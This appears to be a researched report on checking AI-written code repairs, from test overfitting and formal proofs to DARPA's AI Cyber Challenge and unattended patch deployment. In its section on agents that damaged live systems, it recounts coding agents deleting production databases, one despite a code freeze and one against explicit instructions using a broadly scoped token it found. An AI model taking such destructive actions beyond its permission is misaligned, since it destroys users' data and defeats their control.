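To find out whether a patch works more generally, a team needs tests that did not guide the repair, preferably written by someone who has not seen the patch. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes a benchmark in which one author writes tests from the specification while another writes the reference solution in a separate workspace. Each new group of tests must fail on the previous version of the program and pass on the new version and all later ones.

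Without such separation, Cai and colleagues found tests that accepted the model's patch but rejected the developers' fix. In their sample of faulty generated tests and related errors, 46 of 185 cases lacked a condition needed to trigger the bug. A test without that condition would probably pass on the buggy code too.

Extra tests are better at preventing new bugs than at making repairs complete. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes UnsatGuided, a method that gave the older repair tool Nopol extra tests generated from the buggy program. With these tests, Nopol's patches caused fewer regressions in 16 of 19 relevant cases. They fixed the original bug more completely in only two cases and less completely in two others, as one might expect when the tests come from faulty code.

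Rejecting bad patches is also easier than producing good ones. Another method, Opad, checked for crashes and memory errors and rejected 321 of 427 overfitted patches without needing the correct output for comparison. But when researchers built it into a repair tool, the tool correctly repaired only one more bug. Filtering saves reviewers' time, but the system still has to find a correct patch.

Filters can discard good patches too. In SWT-Bench, a benchmark for tests that reproduce reported bugs, researchers used generated tests to select patches. Of the patches kept, 47.8% solved the task, but the filter discarded 80% of the patches that would have solved it. This may suit a team with many candidate patches for each bug, but not a team with only one.

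A test that fails on the buggy program and passes on the reference fix may still be unable to tell other good patches from bad ones. SWEPatchTest, a benchmark with 619 tasks and more than 82,000 patches, measures how often this happens. With the best method tested, the generated tests failed on the buggy program and passed on the reference fix in 59.3% of tasks, but in only 9.2% of tasks did they also accept every sampled correct patch and reject every sampled wrong one. This standard is demanding because one mistake on one patch counts as failure, and the labels come from benchmark tests that can be wrong. Still, the gap shows that a test's success on one buggy version and one fix is weak evidence that it will judge other patches correctly.

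### Working backwards from the patch

A reviewer who has read the bug report may see what they expect to see in the patch. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, try to avoid this by hiding the report. Their system, RETRACE, works in three steps:

1. A model reads the report and the agent's search through the code, but not the patch, and explains what the repair should do and why.
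2. A model reads the patch and the record of how the agent wrote it, with the report removed, and describes the problem that the patch seems to solve.
3. The system compares that description with the real report, and the patch with the intended repair. If they don't match, it tells the agent what to revise.

If an agent excluded only 1900 from the leap years, the model in the second step would probably describe a problem with that one year. If the user had complained about century years in general, comparing the model's description with the user's would show that the patch was too narrow. But if the user had mentioned only 1900, the two descriptions would match and the overfitted patch would pass.

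RETRACE raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that GPT-5 mini solved from 56.2% to 63.2%, and the share that the stronger MiniMax-2.5 solved from 75.8% to 79.4%. The gains were larger with different agent software, OpenHands, where the scores rose from 37.5% to 56.7% and from 62.5% to 70.0%, respectively. Asking the model to review and revise its own work helped less, which suggests that hiding the report was useful and that the benefit did not come only from extra computation. These scores are based on the benchmark's own tests, so some of the additional fixes may be overfitted to those tests.

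Some systems have the agent challenge its own patch without hiding anything from it. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) prompts the agent to assume that its patch is wrong and look for a concrete reason why it fails, up to three times. The prompt warns against taking the expected answer from what the current code returns, but an agent that misread the report may misread it again during the review.

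### Comparing patches without running them

Running a project's tests can require a lot of setup, so some researchers have models predict the results by reading the code. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) asked models whether two patches for the same bug would pass and fail the same tests. The models could explore the code and read the tests but not run them.

The researchers compared ordinary and structured reasoning for judging whether two patches were equivalent. In structured reasoning, the model had to state what each patch changes, trace what each test would do with both patches, and give a specific counterexample if the results differed.

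One pair of patches was meant to make Django correctly display years before 1000 with two digits. Both looked right, and the model judged them equivalent when it used ordinary reasoning. It had assumed that the `format` function called in one patch was Python's standard function. The structured form led the model to look up the name and find that Django defines its own `format` in that file. That function expects a date, not a number, so the patch would have crashed.

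On 170 deliberately difficult pairs of patches, structured reasoning raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.2% to 88.8%, but took about 2.8 times as many steps. In roughly half of the remaining errors, the model missed a real difference between the patches. On a separate set of 200 agent patches, half of them correct, the model compared each patch with the developers' fix. Its accuracy was 93.0% with structured reasoning and 87.0% without it. Measuring only the similarity of the two patches' text was 73% accurate.

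These results apply to patches for which a correct fix and suitable tests already exist. This makes the method useful for training and grading agents, but an agent repairing a new bug has no developers' fix to compare with. An answer also counted as right if it matched the test results, so a model could score perfectly and still approve every overfitted patch that passes the tests.

A model can fill in a structured argument and still get a step wrong. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) describes a way to translate an agent's reasoning steps into formal statements that software can check. The software confirmed the agent's reasoning in 13 of 20 cases involving variables that a program might use before giving them a value.

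## Proving behaviour for every input

A test checks the leap-year function for one year, whereas a formal proof covers every year. A proof requires a precise statement of what the program should do, a mathematical model of how the program and its machine behave, and a proof checker, a small program that verifies every step of the argument.

The precise statement is a formal specification. For the leap-year function it could be:

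for every year *y*, is_leap(*y*) is True if and only if 400 divides *y*, or 4 divides *y* and 100 does not.

Both wrong patches from the previous section fail this specification. The one that excludes only 1900 returns True for 1800, and the one that excludes every century year returns False for 2000. The years 1800 and 2000 are counterexamples, inputs for which the statement is false, and one counterexample makes a proof impossible.

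The corrected function, `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`, has a short proof with two cases that cover every year. If 4 doesn't divide the year, the function returns False, which is correct because 400 can't divide the year either. If 4 does divide the year, the function returns True exactly when 100 doesn't divide it or 400 does, which is what the specification requires.

Proofs about real programs are far longer. In proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean, a person or a model writes the proof, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models because the checker will reject any nonsense the model produces, and the model will have to try again.

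### Repair guided by counterexamples

A verifier is a tool that tries to prove a specification and often returns a counterexample when it fails. A repair system can give that counterexample to a language model, let the model edit the code, and run the verifier again. On the leap-year function, the loop might go like this:

| Round | Code | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `year % 4 == 0` | 1900 |
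| 2 | `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900` | 1800 |
| 3 | `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0` | 2000 |
| 4 | `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)` | none |

An ordinary repair loop whose only failing test was for 1900 would have stopped after the second round. The verifier keeps supplying new failing inputs as long as any exist. The loop may still never finish if the model adds only one exception per counterexample, because there will always be another century year that fails.

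*A New Era in Software Security* (Tihanyi, Jain and colleagues, 2023) presents ESBMC-AI, an early system of this kind for C programs. Its verifier, ESBMC, is a bounded model checker. It translates all runs of a program up to a set length into a logical formula, and a solver searches for a run that breaks a safety rule. If the solver finds one, the language model receives the code, the broken rule, the line number and the counterexample. A clean result may not cover runs longer than the limit.

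In one example, a program multiplied 456,533 by itself and stored the result in a 32-bit variable, which can hold numbers only up to 2,147,483,647. When asked about the code, GPT-3.5 answered that the product was 208,598,234,889 and would fit. (The product is 208,422,380,089, although the paper calls the model's figure correct.) After receiving ESBMC's report of an overflow on that line, the model switched to a 64-bit variable, and the new version passed.

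ESBMC-AI repaired 90% of one type of buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its input. It also repaired 86% of divisions by zero and about 70% each of addition overflows and accesses outside an array. The sample size is unclear. The 2023 version of the paper gives 50,000 programs in its summary but later describes an assessment of "over 1,000", while a later version by Tihanyi, Charalambous and colleagues gives 50,000 in both places and reports the same rates.

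A repaired program could pass the verifier and no longer do its job. Deleting the multiplication, for example, would also have removed the overflow. The later version therefore had at least three experts check each patch.

A model may also change the program to make it easier to prove. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) guards against this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It lets a model add the hints Dafny often needs, such as facts that stay true each time a loop repeats, but blocks changes to the program's logic. With this safeguard and two other aids, Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced correct proofs for 86% of a standard set of programs, 16 percentage points more than without them.

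### Programmers working with a prover

In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model helped people write fixes that a prover would accept. They randomly divided volunteers into two groups and gave them up to two hours to repair nine faulty programs in the language Eiffel. Ten people could consult GPT-4o mini, and 15 worked without AI. A prover checked each attempt against the program's contracts, which state what must be true before and after each operation, and nobody ran the programs.

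The group without AI solved more tasks and submitted fewer wrong answers. Nobody with AI solved the hardest task, a search for the first occurrence of a value in a sorted list. Some participants fell into what the researchers call a "hallucination loop", in which the model suggested a plausible fix, the prover rejected it, and the participant wasted time by continuing to try to make it work.

Novices did better with AI, while experienced programmers did better without it. The groups were too small for a detailed statistical analysis. All four people who did not attend had been assigned to the AI group, which may have made the groups less comparable.

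*Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, by contrast, reports a 2025 experiment in which master's students each solved one Dafny problem with ChatGPT and another without it. They did significantly better with ChatGPT, especially when they wrote good prompts. This is compatible with the benefit to novices in the Eiffel experiment. Both studies used models that are now old and measured how well a model assists a person, whereas by late 2026 models were writing long proofs themselves.

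### Turning fuzz tests into proofs

The largest example comes from Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company. In October 2026 they announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software.

Libraries in OSS-Fuzz come with small test programs that pass a fuzzer's data to the library. Anthropic and Theorem automatically converted these programs into formal specifications. In simplified form, each one states:

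for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the test program exits normally.

A normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude proved that 239 test programs, about two per library, exit normally on every input below the size limit. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

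If even one of those inputs causes a crash, the statement is false and can't be proved, so trying to prove the statements exposed defects. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and wrote fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In some cases Claude had to patch a library before it could complete the proof. Such a proof covers only the patched version, so people who still run the old release don't benefit from it.

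The proofs are about the machine instructions that a processor executes, rather than the C code they were compiled from. A compiler can introduce errors that a proof about the source code would not detect. Working on compiled code also meant that nobody had to rewrite the libraries in a language designed for verification.

The proofs cover instructions for RISC-V, a processor design, and assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V machine running Linux. Each test program runs as a single thread, so it does one thing at a time. The model doesn't cover faulty hardware or dynamic linking, in which a program loads shared code when it starts. The proofs don't apply to parts of a library that the test programs never use.

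Most desktop computers and servers use other processor designs, and the same C code can behave differently when compiled for them. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that two companies, Zellic and V12, used frontier models and expert guidance to prove how a complete program behaves on Linux with an x86 processor, the type in most personal computers. x86 instructions are considerably harder to model than RISC-V's. Leip believes this is the first published proof of its kind, but it covers one program, whereas Anthropic and Theorem covered 239.

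### How the effort compares with earlier proofs

The usual example of how much work formal verification takes is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Verifying 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 435 lines of C per person-year and 23 lines of proof for each line of C.

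Other projects needed less proof per line of code. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) cites a Haskell library project that needed 8.9 lines of proof per line of code.

Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, or 900 times as many as seL4 has. In an example from OpenNET, a program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Such proofs are too long for people to read, but nobody has to read them if the checker and the specification are sound.

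The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much harder than proving that a program doesn't crash, so these figures don't show that Claude did 900 times as much work. Anthropic's project also involved experts. It credits 15 people, some of whom presumably worked on the machine model and the conversion of fuzz tests, which many proofs could then share. The main change is that a team can now spread such work over more than a hundred libraries instead of spending decades of labour on one kernel.

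Reducing the work of proof matters even more for software that changes often, because a proof applies to one version of a program and every repair means redoing at least part of it. Lean (2026) explains that solver-based proofs of whole programs used to be too brittle, because small edits could make them fail. If a model can rebuild the proof after each patch, a repair loop can use proof as a routine check.

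### What the proof takes for granted

A faulty proof checker could accept an invalid proof. Developers reduce this risk by keeping the checker small, and Kleppmann notes that the checker itself can be verified. Developers can also run the same proof through independently written checkers. According to Lean, disagreements between such checkers have exposed bugs that neither checker would have revealed alone.

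A bigger risk is that the mathematical model doesn't match the software in use. Suppose someone verifies the corrected leap-year function but connects it to a database that stores years as two digits. The database passes 1900 to the function as 00. Since 400 divides 0, the function correctly returns True for the year 0, so the proof is still valid, but the software wrongly reports 1900 as a leap year.

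The gap can be wider when an AI model translates a program into a formal language and then proves facts about the translation. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe a software toolkit in Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs, including timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, accept that the bugs were real but argue that the exercise did not show the toolkit to be correct, because a checked proof covers only the formal model and specification that someone wrote.

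Finding bugs this way requires less trust in the translation than certifying that none remain. An engineer can run the real program to check whether a bug found in the translation exists, but if the translation leaves a bug out, the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look further.

### Specifications that are wrong or too weak

Even with a perfect checker and machine model, a proof shows only that the program meets its specification. The original leap-year function never crashes when given a year, so it meets a no-crash specification even though it is wrong about 1900. A program that exits immediately meets that specification too. When a model patches a library to complete a no-crash proof, a team still needs tests or a stronger specification to check that the library works correctly.

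Some of the October work covered more than crashes. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matches a formal description of the behaviour of CPython, the standard interpreter.

The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining 850 or so were known exceptions. Testing was useful even after the proof because the formal description of CPython could have been wrong, and running CPython could reveal errors in it.

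A specification can be true and still leave out the main purpose of the software. In an earlier project that kirancodes calls a landmark in *log who watches the watchers*, ten agents built and verified another compression library, lean-zip. Lorica (2026) explains in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* that a central property is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. This rules out lost data, but a program that returns its input unchanged at both steps also satisfies the property and compresses nothing.

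Other specifications are trivially true. The statement "for every year that 400 divides but 4 does not, is_leap returns the correct answer" holds for any function because no such year exists, so a prover will accept it. Two contradictory conditions can be much harder to notice in a specification with dozens of them.

A model can also copy a fault from the code into the specification. If it reads the original leap-year function, it may specify that the function returns True exactly when 4 divides the year. The proof then takes one line, but the function still wrongly returns True for 1900. A generated test that expects the faulty answer has the same problem, but people may be less likely to question a result described as "proved". Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is formally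 verified, because people use the term to mean many different things.

Even research benchmarks can contain many faulty specifications. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports an audit of CLEVER, a benchmark for writing verified programs in Lean, by agents based on three models. The audit found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the 161 entries. Because these specifications came with the benchmark, the result doesn't measure how often models write weak or trivial specifications themselves. It does show that specialists can accept a wrong specification, and that a high score on such a benchmark may partly reflect proofs of the wrong statement.

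A prover can detect some faulty specifications by finding conflicts between their parts. In one of the Eiffel tasks, the fault was in the contract for a 24-hour clock. One condition allowed setting the hour to 24, while another required the hour to stay below 24, so the proof failed. If both conditions had allowed 24, the prover would not have detected the fault.

A team can also test a specification by trying to prove that programs it knows are wrong satisfy it. The leap-year rule should reject the two faulty patches and a function that always returns True. If any of them passes, the specification is too weak. To catch contradictory conditions, the team can use a solver to find an input that meets them all. Neither check will reveal a rule that is precise and consistent but differs from what the owner wants.

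Someone who knows the intended behaviour has to examine the specification. *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from GitHub and Microsoft in which a team reviews and approves a description of what the software should do before an agent writes the code. A verifier called Verus then checks the proof, and tests cover the parts the agent can't prove. The approved description still has to be translated into a formal specification, and a mistake in translation could produce a valid proof of something the team never approved.

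## Applying fixes without a person's approval

A patch that has passed its tests, or even been verified by a proof, helps only once it reaches the running software. When a system releases patches without a person's approval, companies limit the harm from wrong ones with safeguards that act during and after the release.

### How a release can catch a bad fix

The system first merges the patch into the main copy of the code and builds a new version of the program. It then sends a small share of traffic, perhaps 1%, to the new version while the rest stays on the old one. Monitoring software compares the two versions' errors, speed and memory use. If the new version looks worse, the system rolls back by returning all traffic to the old one. Otherwise it raises the share in stages until all traffic goes to the new version.

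Suppose an agent releases the leap-year patch that excludes every century year, on a website where a million people a day enter their date of birth. The patched site rejects 29 February 2000. If users' births are spread evenly over 80 years, about one user in 29,000 was born on that date. While the release is limited to 1% of traffic, 10,000 people a day use the new version, and there is a 71% chance that none of a given day's users was born on that date. After the full release, the site rejects about 34 people's dates of birth a day. Monitoring may still miss the fault, because the program doesn't crash and a rejected date looks like a typing mistake.

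Even faults that aren't rare can be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors. Suppose 1% of requests normally fail and a patch raises this to 1.1%. In 10,000 requests, the expected number of failures rises from 100 to 110, but chance alone often moves the count by 10. The system would need about 80,000 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A team that can't wait that long has to let small regressions through or roll back many good patches.

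Rolling back restores the old code but not the old data. If the new version saved wrong dates, the old version will still read them. If it converted the records to a new format, the old version may not be able to read them.

| Safeguard | What it can catch or undo | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before the merge | Wrong behaviour that a test covers | Untested inputs, and conditions found only in the live system |
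| Release to a small share of traffic | Frequent crashes and errors, while few users have the new version | Rare inputs, and overload that appears only at full traffic |
| Monitoring | Sudden changes in errors, speed or memory use | Wrong answers that cause no error, and damage that builds up over weeks |
| Automatic rollback | Faults that monitoring detects, if the old version still works | Corrupted data, deleted files and payments already sent |
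| Backups and delayed deletion | Lost data, if someone notices in time | Wrong data that the system has copied into every backup |

### Restarting, reconfiguring or rewriting

Restarting a failing service is sometimes enough without a patch. A restart clears whatever has built up while the service was running, such as memory the program failed to release. It takes seconds and doesn't change the code, but the fault returns, and the service loses any work it held only in memory.

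Configuration changes alter settings such as how much memory a service may use or who may connect to it. A new setting can take effect everywhere within minutes, often without going through the tests used for code changes. Restoring the old setting usually undoes the change, unless the change deleted something. Rewriting the code can remove the cause of the failure, but it takes longest, and a wrong patch may still pass the tests.

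Restarting a service and replacing its database need different permissions. An agent that can only restart the service can cause a short interruption, but one that can replace the database can destroy the company's records while trying to fix a connection error.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest trial of repair without human help was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems had to find and patch security flaws in open-source software written in C and Java. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the teams could not interact with the systems after deploying them.

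Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the competition's rules in *SoK*. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The 48 scored challenges came from 24 real projects. Some covered a whole codebase and others a single change. Organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand so that models could not have learned them in training.

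A system earned one or two points for an input that triggered a flaw and three to six for a patch, with more points for faster submissions. Organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs from every team. After the competition, they also checked the patches by hand.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. Its announcement gives 68% as the share of *identified* flaws patched, but 43 is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and patched 25%.

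The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 such flaws and 11 patches for them, while the later analysis by Zhang and colleagues counted 25 flaws, 12 of which the systems had patched. The teams then searched other software for a share of $1.4 million in prizes. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 more flaws by March 2026.

DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this counts every successful submission as a task, including inputs that only demonstrate a flaw. Total spending was $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one system patched. This includes the cost of searching and of seven teams duplicating each other's work, so a company running one system would probably pay less per flaw.

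Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the score differences to reliability. One challenge, based on the network tool Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space to build, which probably crippled two of the leading systems. Another system's central machine ran out of memory and never recovered. An engineer might have fixed either problem quickly, but the rules did not allow anyone to intervene.

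### Security patches that passed every automatic check

Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to two simpler repair agents, along with the inputs that triggered them. Software checked whether each patched program could be built, no longer failed on the triggering input and passed its functional tests. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed and found that 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from an agent called MultiRetrieval (46%) were wrong. These agents used models from 2025, so current ones may do better.

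Among the more accurate systems in the final, 16% to 21% of patches were wrong. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's own account, reports that the team's system produced patches that passed its internal tests for 42 flaws. The organisers awarded points for 31 of these, so 26% failed the final check. The two calculations probably count repeated or rejected submissions differently.

Some of the simpler agents' wrong patches would also have passed through a staged release. One gave images slightly wrong colours at their edges, which would not raise the error rate. Another removed a call that frees memory, causing a leak that might take days to slow the program down. Others blocked only one of the ways to trigger a flaw. Monitoring ordinary traffic can't reveal an incomplete security fix, because ordinary users don't attack the software.

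The more accurate systems ran extra checks before submitting a patch: they tried several inputs that triggered the flaw, fuzzed the patched program for a few minutes, or had a model criticise the patch. The team Shellphish fuzzed for five minutes and had all its patches accepted, although it may also have patched easier flaws.

The scoring rules were lenient about mistakes. A system lost only about 6% of its points on a challenge if half its submissions were wrong, and 13% if 60% were wrong. These figures fit the formula

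multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the share of submissions that were correct. Under such a rule, a team can often gain by submitting doubtful patches. Only 32% of the patches from Theori, which came third, were correct, and its penalty of 16.3 points cost it second place. A company that applied those patches unattended would suffer the consequences of every wrong one.

### Repairing infrastructure settings

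Companies often describe their servers, networks and permissions in text files, a practice known as infrastructure as code. A tool such as Terraform reads the files and changes the live system to match. These files rarely come with tests, so a model's repair must be checked another way.

*IaC-Guard-V* (Lokesh Chauhan, 2026) accepts a repair only if it passes three automatic checks. The scanning software must be able to read the new file, must no longer report the targeted security problem, and must not report any new kind of problem. If a repair fails, the model receives the scanner's results and can try twice more.

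The benchmark has 50 faulty Terraform files and 20 for Kubernetes, which runs applications across many machines. The table shows the percentage of repairs that passed all three gates.

| Model | Terraform, one attempt | Terraform, with feedback | Kubernetes, one attempt | Kubernetes, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
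| Llama 4 Maverick | 50 | 70 | 45 | 100 |

Feedback helped more than a stronger model did. Maverick with feedback passed on 79% of the 70 files at $0.002 per accepted repair, while Opus without feedback passed on 61% at $0.029. In one case, Sonnet had to turn on disk encryption but instead removed the servers' public internet addresses. The scanner still reported the missing encryption, and Sonnet corrected the file on its next attempt.

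If Sonnet had both turned on encryption and removed the addresses, the repair could have passed all three gates while cutting users off from the service. The gates check for security warnings but don't test whether the system works. Deleting a database from the file would remove all the warnings about that database, and Terraform would then delete the real one. Lokesh Chauhan measures how much of the file each repair changes but doesn't limit the amount. Terraform can list its planned changes in advance, so a team could require a person's approval whenever that list includes a deletion.

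### More flaws than engineers can fix

Companies have a strong reason to automate approval because models now find security flaws faster than engineers can fix them. ProPublica viewed a recording of a mid-May 2026 Microsoft meeting about flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. A manager described "a mad dash" to catch up before attackers had similar models. The team expected attackers to have them by the end of that month.

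In April alone, the model found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, which organisations use to manage documents. The SharePoint team expected to start on the important ones in August and then move on to about 300 moderate ones. On 14 July, Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 flaws across its products, compared with just over 200 in June, which industry experts said was already a record. Fixing the worst flaws first carries a risk because minor ones stay open for longer. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic who used to work at the US National Security Agency, told ProPublica that an attacker can combine four minor flaws into a serious one.

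The backlog is also large in open-source software. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures from May 2026, when the company's project had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. It had reported 530 of them to maintainers, and 75 of those had a patch. The project had not yet reported most of the flaws, so faster patching alone would not have cleared the backlog.

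People can still handle a smaller number of reports. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used AI to find flaws in the Linux kernel. Their 59 reports had led to 38 merged fixes by November 2026. For its own products, Microsoft sends confirmed AI findings through the same process as other code changes, and each finding has an owner and a proposed fix (Microsoft, 2026).

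The case for skipping review depends on how long review takes. Let *w* be the probability that a patch is wrong, *d* the number of days that review would delay it, *h* the daily chance that someone exploits the flaw, *L* the cost of an attack and *C* the cost of a wrong patch. Assume that a reviewer would catch every wrong patch and that a wrong patch leaves the flaw open. Applying the patch unattended is then worthwhile if

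(1 − *w*)*hdL* > *wC*.

Suppose 20% of patches are wrong and the daily chance of an attack is 0.1%. If review takes 60 days, unattended patching is the better choice when an attack would do more than about four times as much harm as a wrong patch. If review takes one day, an attack would have to do 250 times as much harm. Accepting unreviewed patches is therefore more reasonable when the backlog is long, or when something limits the harm from a wrong patch, such as a staged release with a reliable way to undo it.

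The value of *w* depends on the kind of flaw. Liu and colleagues tested repairs to 46 access-control flaws, which let users see or change things they shouldn't. A repair had to block the reported attack without refusing legitimate requests. Models working alone in a single attempt succeeded 38% of the time on average, while Claude Code, the best agent, succeeded 79% of the time. Unless its tests rejected the faulty patches, an unattended system using Claude Code would apply them to about a fifth of these flaws, leaving the flaws open or locking out legitimate users.

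### Agents that damaged live systems

In the best-documented accidents, agents caused damage mainly by running commands on live systems, rather than by writing faulty patches. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was trying out the platform. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", but the agent could still delete the data because the platform did not block such commands during the freeze.

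The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that engineers let Amazon's Kiro agent change a live system in December 2025. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing service was down for 13 hours. Amazon disputes this report. It blames a misconfigured role, meaning that the engineer's account had the wrong permissions, and says the same thing could happen with any tool. It also says the fault affected one cost-reporting service in one region.

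These accounts are compatible. The agent chose a destructive repair, and its permissions allowed it. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems, although The Stack notes that the company did not say whether this covers access by agents.

The clearest account of a missing safeguard concerns PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

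*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, explains the deletion from the side of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the account. Customers who deleted a database on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by software took effect immediately. The backups also disappeared from view.

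Before the PocketOS accident, a customer asked on Railway's support forum for help recovering data deleted on 13 April. An employee replied in the thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that the 48-hour delay on deletions did not apply to those requested by software. After the accident, Railway extended the delay to those requests and to the deletion of backups. It also planned to make it clearer that customers could choose tokens with narrower permissions.

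OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but Railway later recovered the database. A delay before deletion now gives customers time to notice a mistake. It would not help if an agent filled the database with wrong values, because the delay applies only to deletions.

Railway's own agent is supposed to hold destructive changes until a user has reviewed them. However, in the thread *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo complains that the agent deleted a database and its disk after being asked to analyse a connection error. This is one customer's claim, and the thread contains no public explanation from Railway.

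Having a person carry out the change doesn't guarantee safety either. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of outages in its online shop, before someone removed the reference. Amazon says that none of the outages involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI at all. In that one, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal page.

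Nobody knows how often such accidents happen per agent or per change. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells security software, and its count leaves out the times when agents worked safely. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. An organisation that merges thousands of AI-written changes may well have had at least one outage, even if the failure rate per change is low.

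### Merging without a human reviewer

CircleCI, which sells software for building and testing code, uses an agent for much of its code review. Webster (2026) explains in *How we built a software factory that builds itself* that once an engineer approves a plan, agents write the code, test it and respond to problems. A review agent compares each change with the codebase's rules and either approves it or asks for corrections.

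The review agent has examined more than 5,000 changes across the company and approved nearly 3,900, or about 78%. In the three codebases used to develop the system, merges rose from 21 a week in June 2026 to 164 a week in November, and agents proposed 130 of the 164. In one codebase, the median time to merge a change fell from 23.1 hours in August to 0.9 hours in November.

These figures show that the system is fast, but an agent that approved many faulty changes could produce the same figures. The 22% that the system did not approve could include both real defects and false alarms. A better measure would be how often engineers later had to reverse or repair changes the system approved, compared with changes that people had reviewed. Faster merging also leaves less time to notice a fault before other changes build on it, which can make rolling back harder.

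A plan approved in advance can settle what the software should do, but it can't show whether the finished code does it. The safest patches to merge without a person's approval are therefore small ones that have a test to distinguish correct code from defective code, don't affect stored data or permissions, and replace a version the system can restore. Twill, the hiring marketplace, similarly requires an owner's approval for changes to its database.

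## What people still decide

Any company that repairs software with agents has to choose what a person will examine, and when. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | Main cost | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every patch | The code, its description and the test results | Reading time that grows with every patch | Defects the reviewer misses or approves out of habit |
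| Approve only risky patches | The same, for patches that a rule or risk score selects | Less reading, plus upkeep of the rules | Those defects, plus any in patches that looked safe |
| Write requirements and scenarios, read no code | How the software behaved | Time spent specifying the software | Whatever the requirements leave out, and code that is hard to change |
| Audit samples afterwards | A random selection of released patches | Little reading, but repairs come after the harm | Every wrong patch, until someone finds it |

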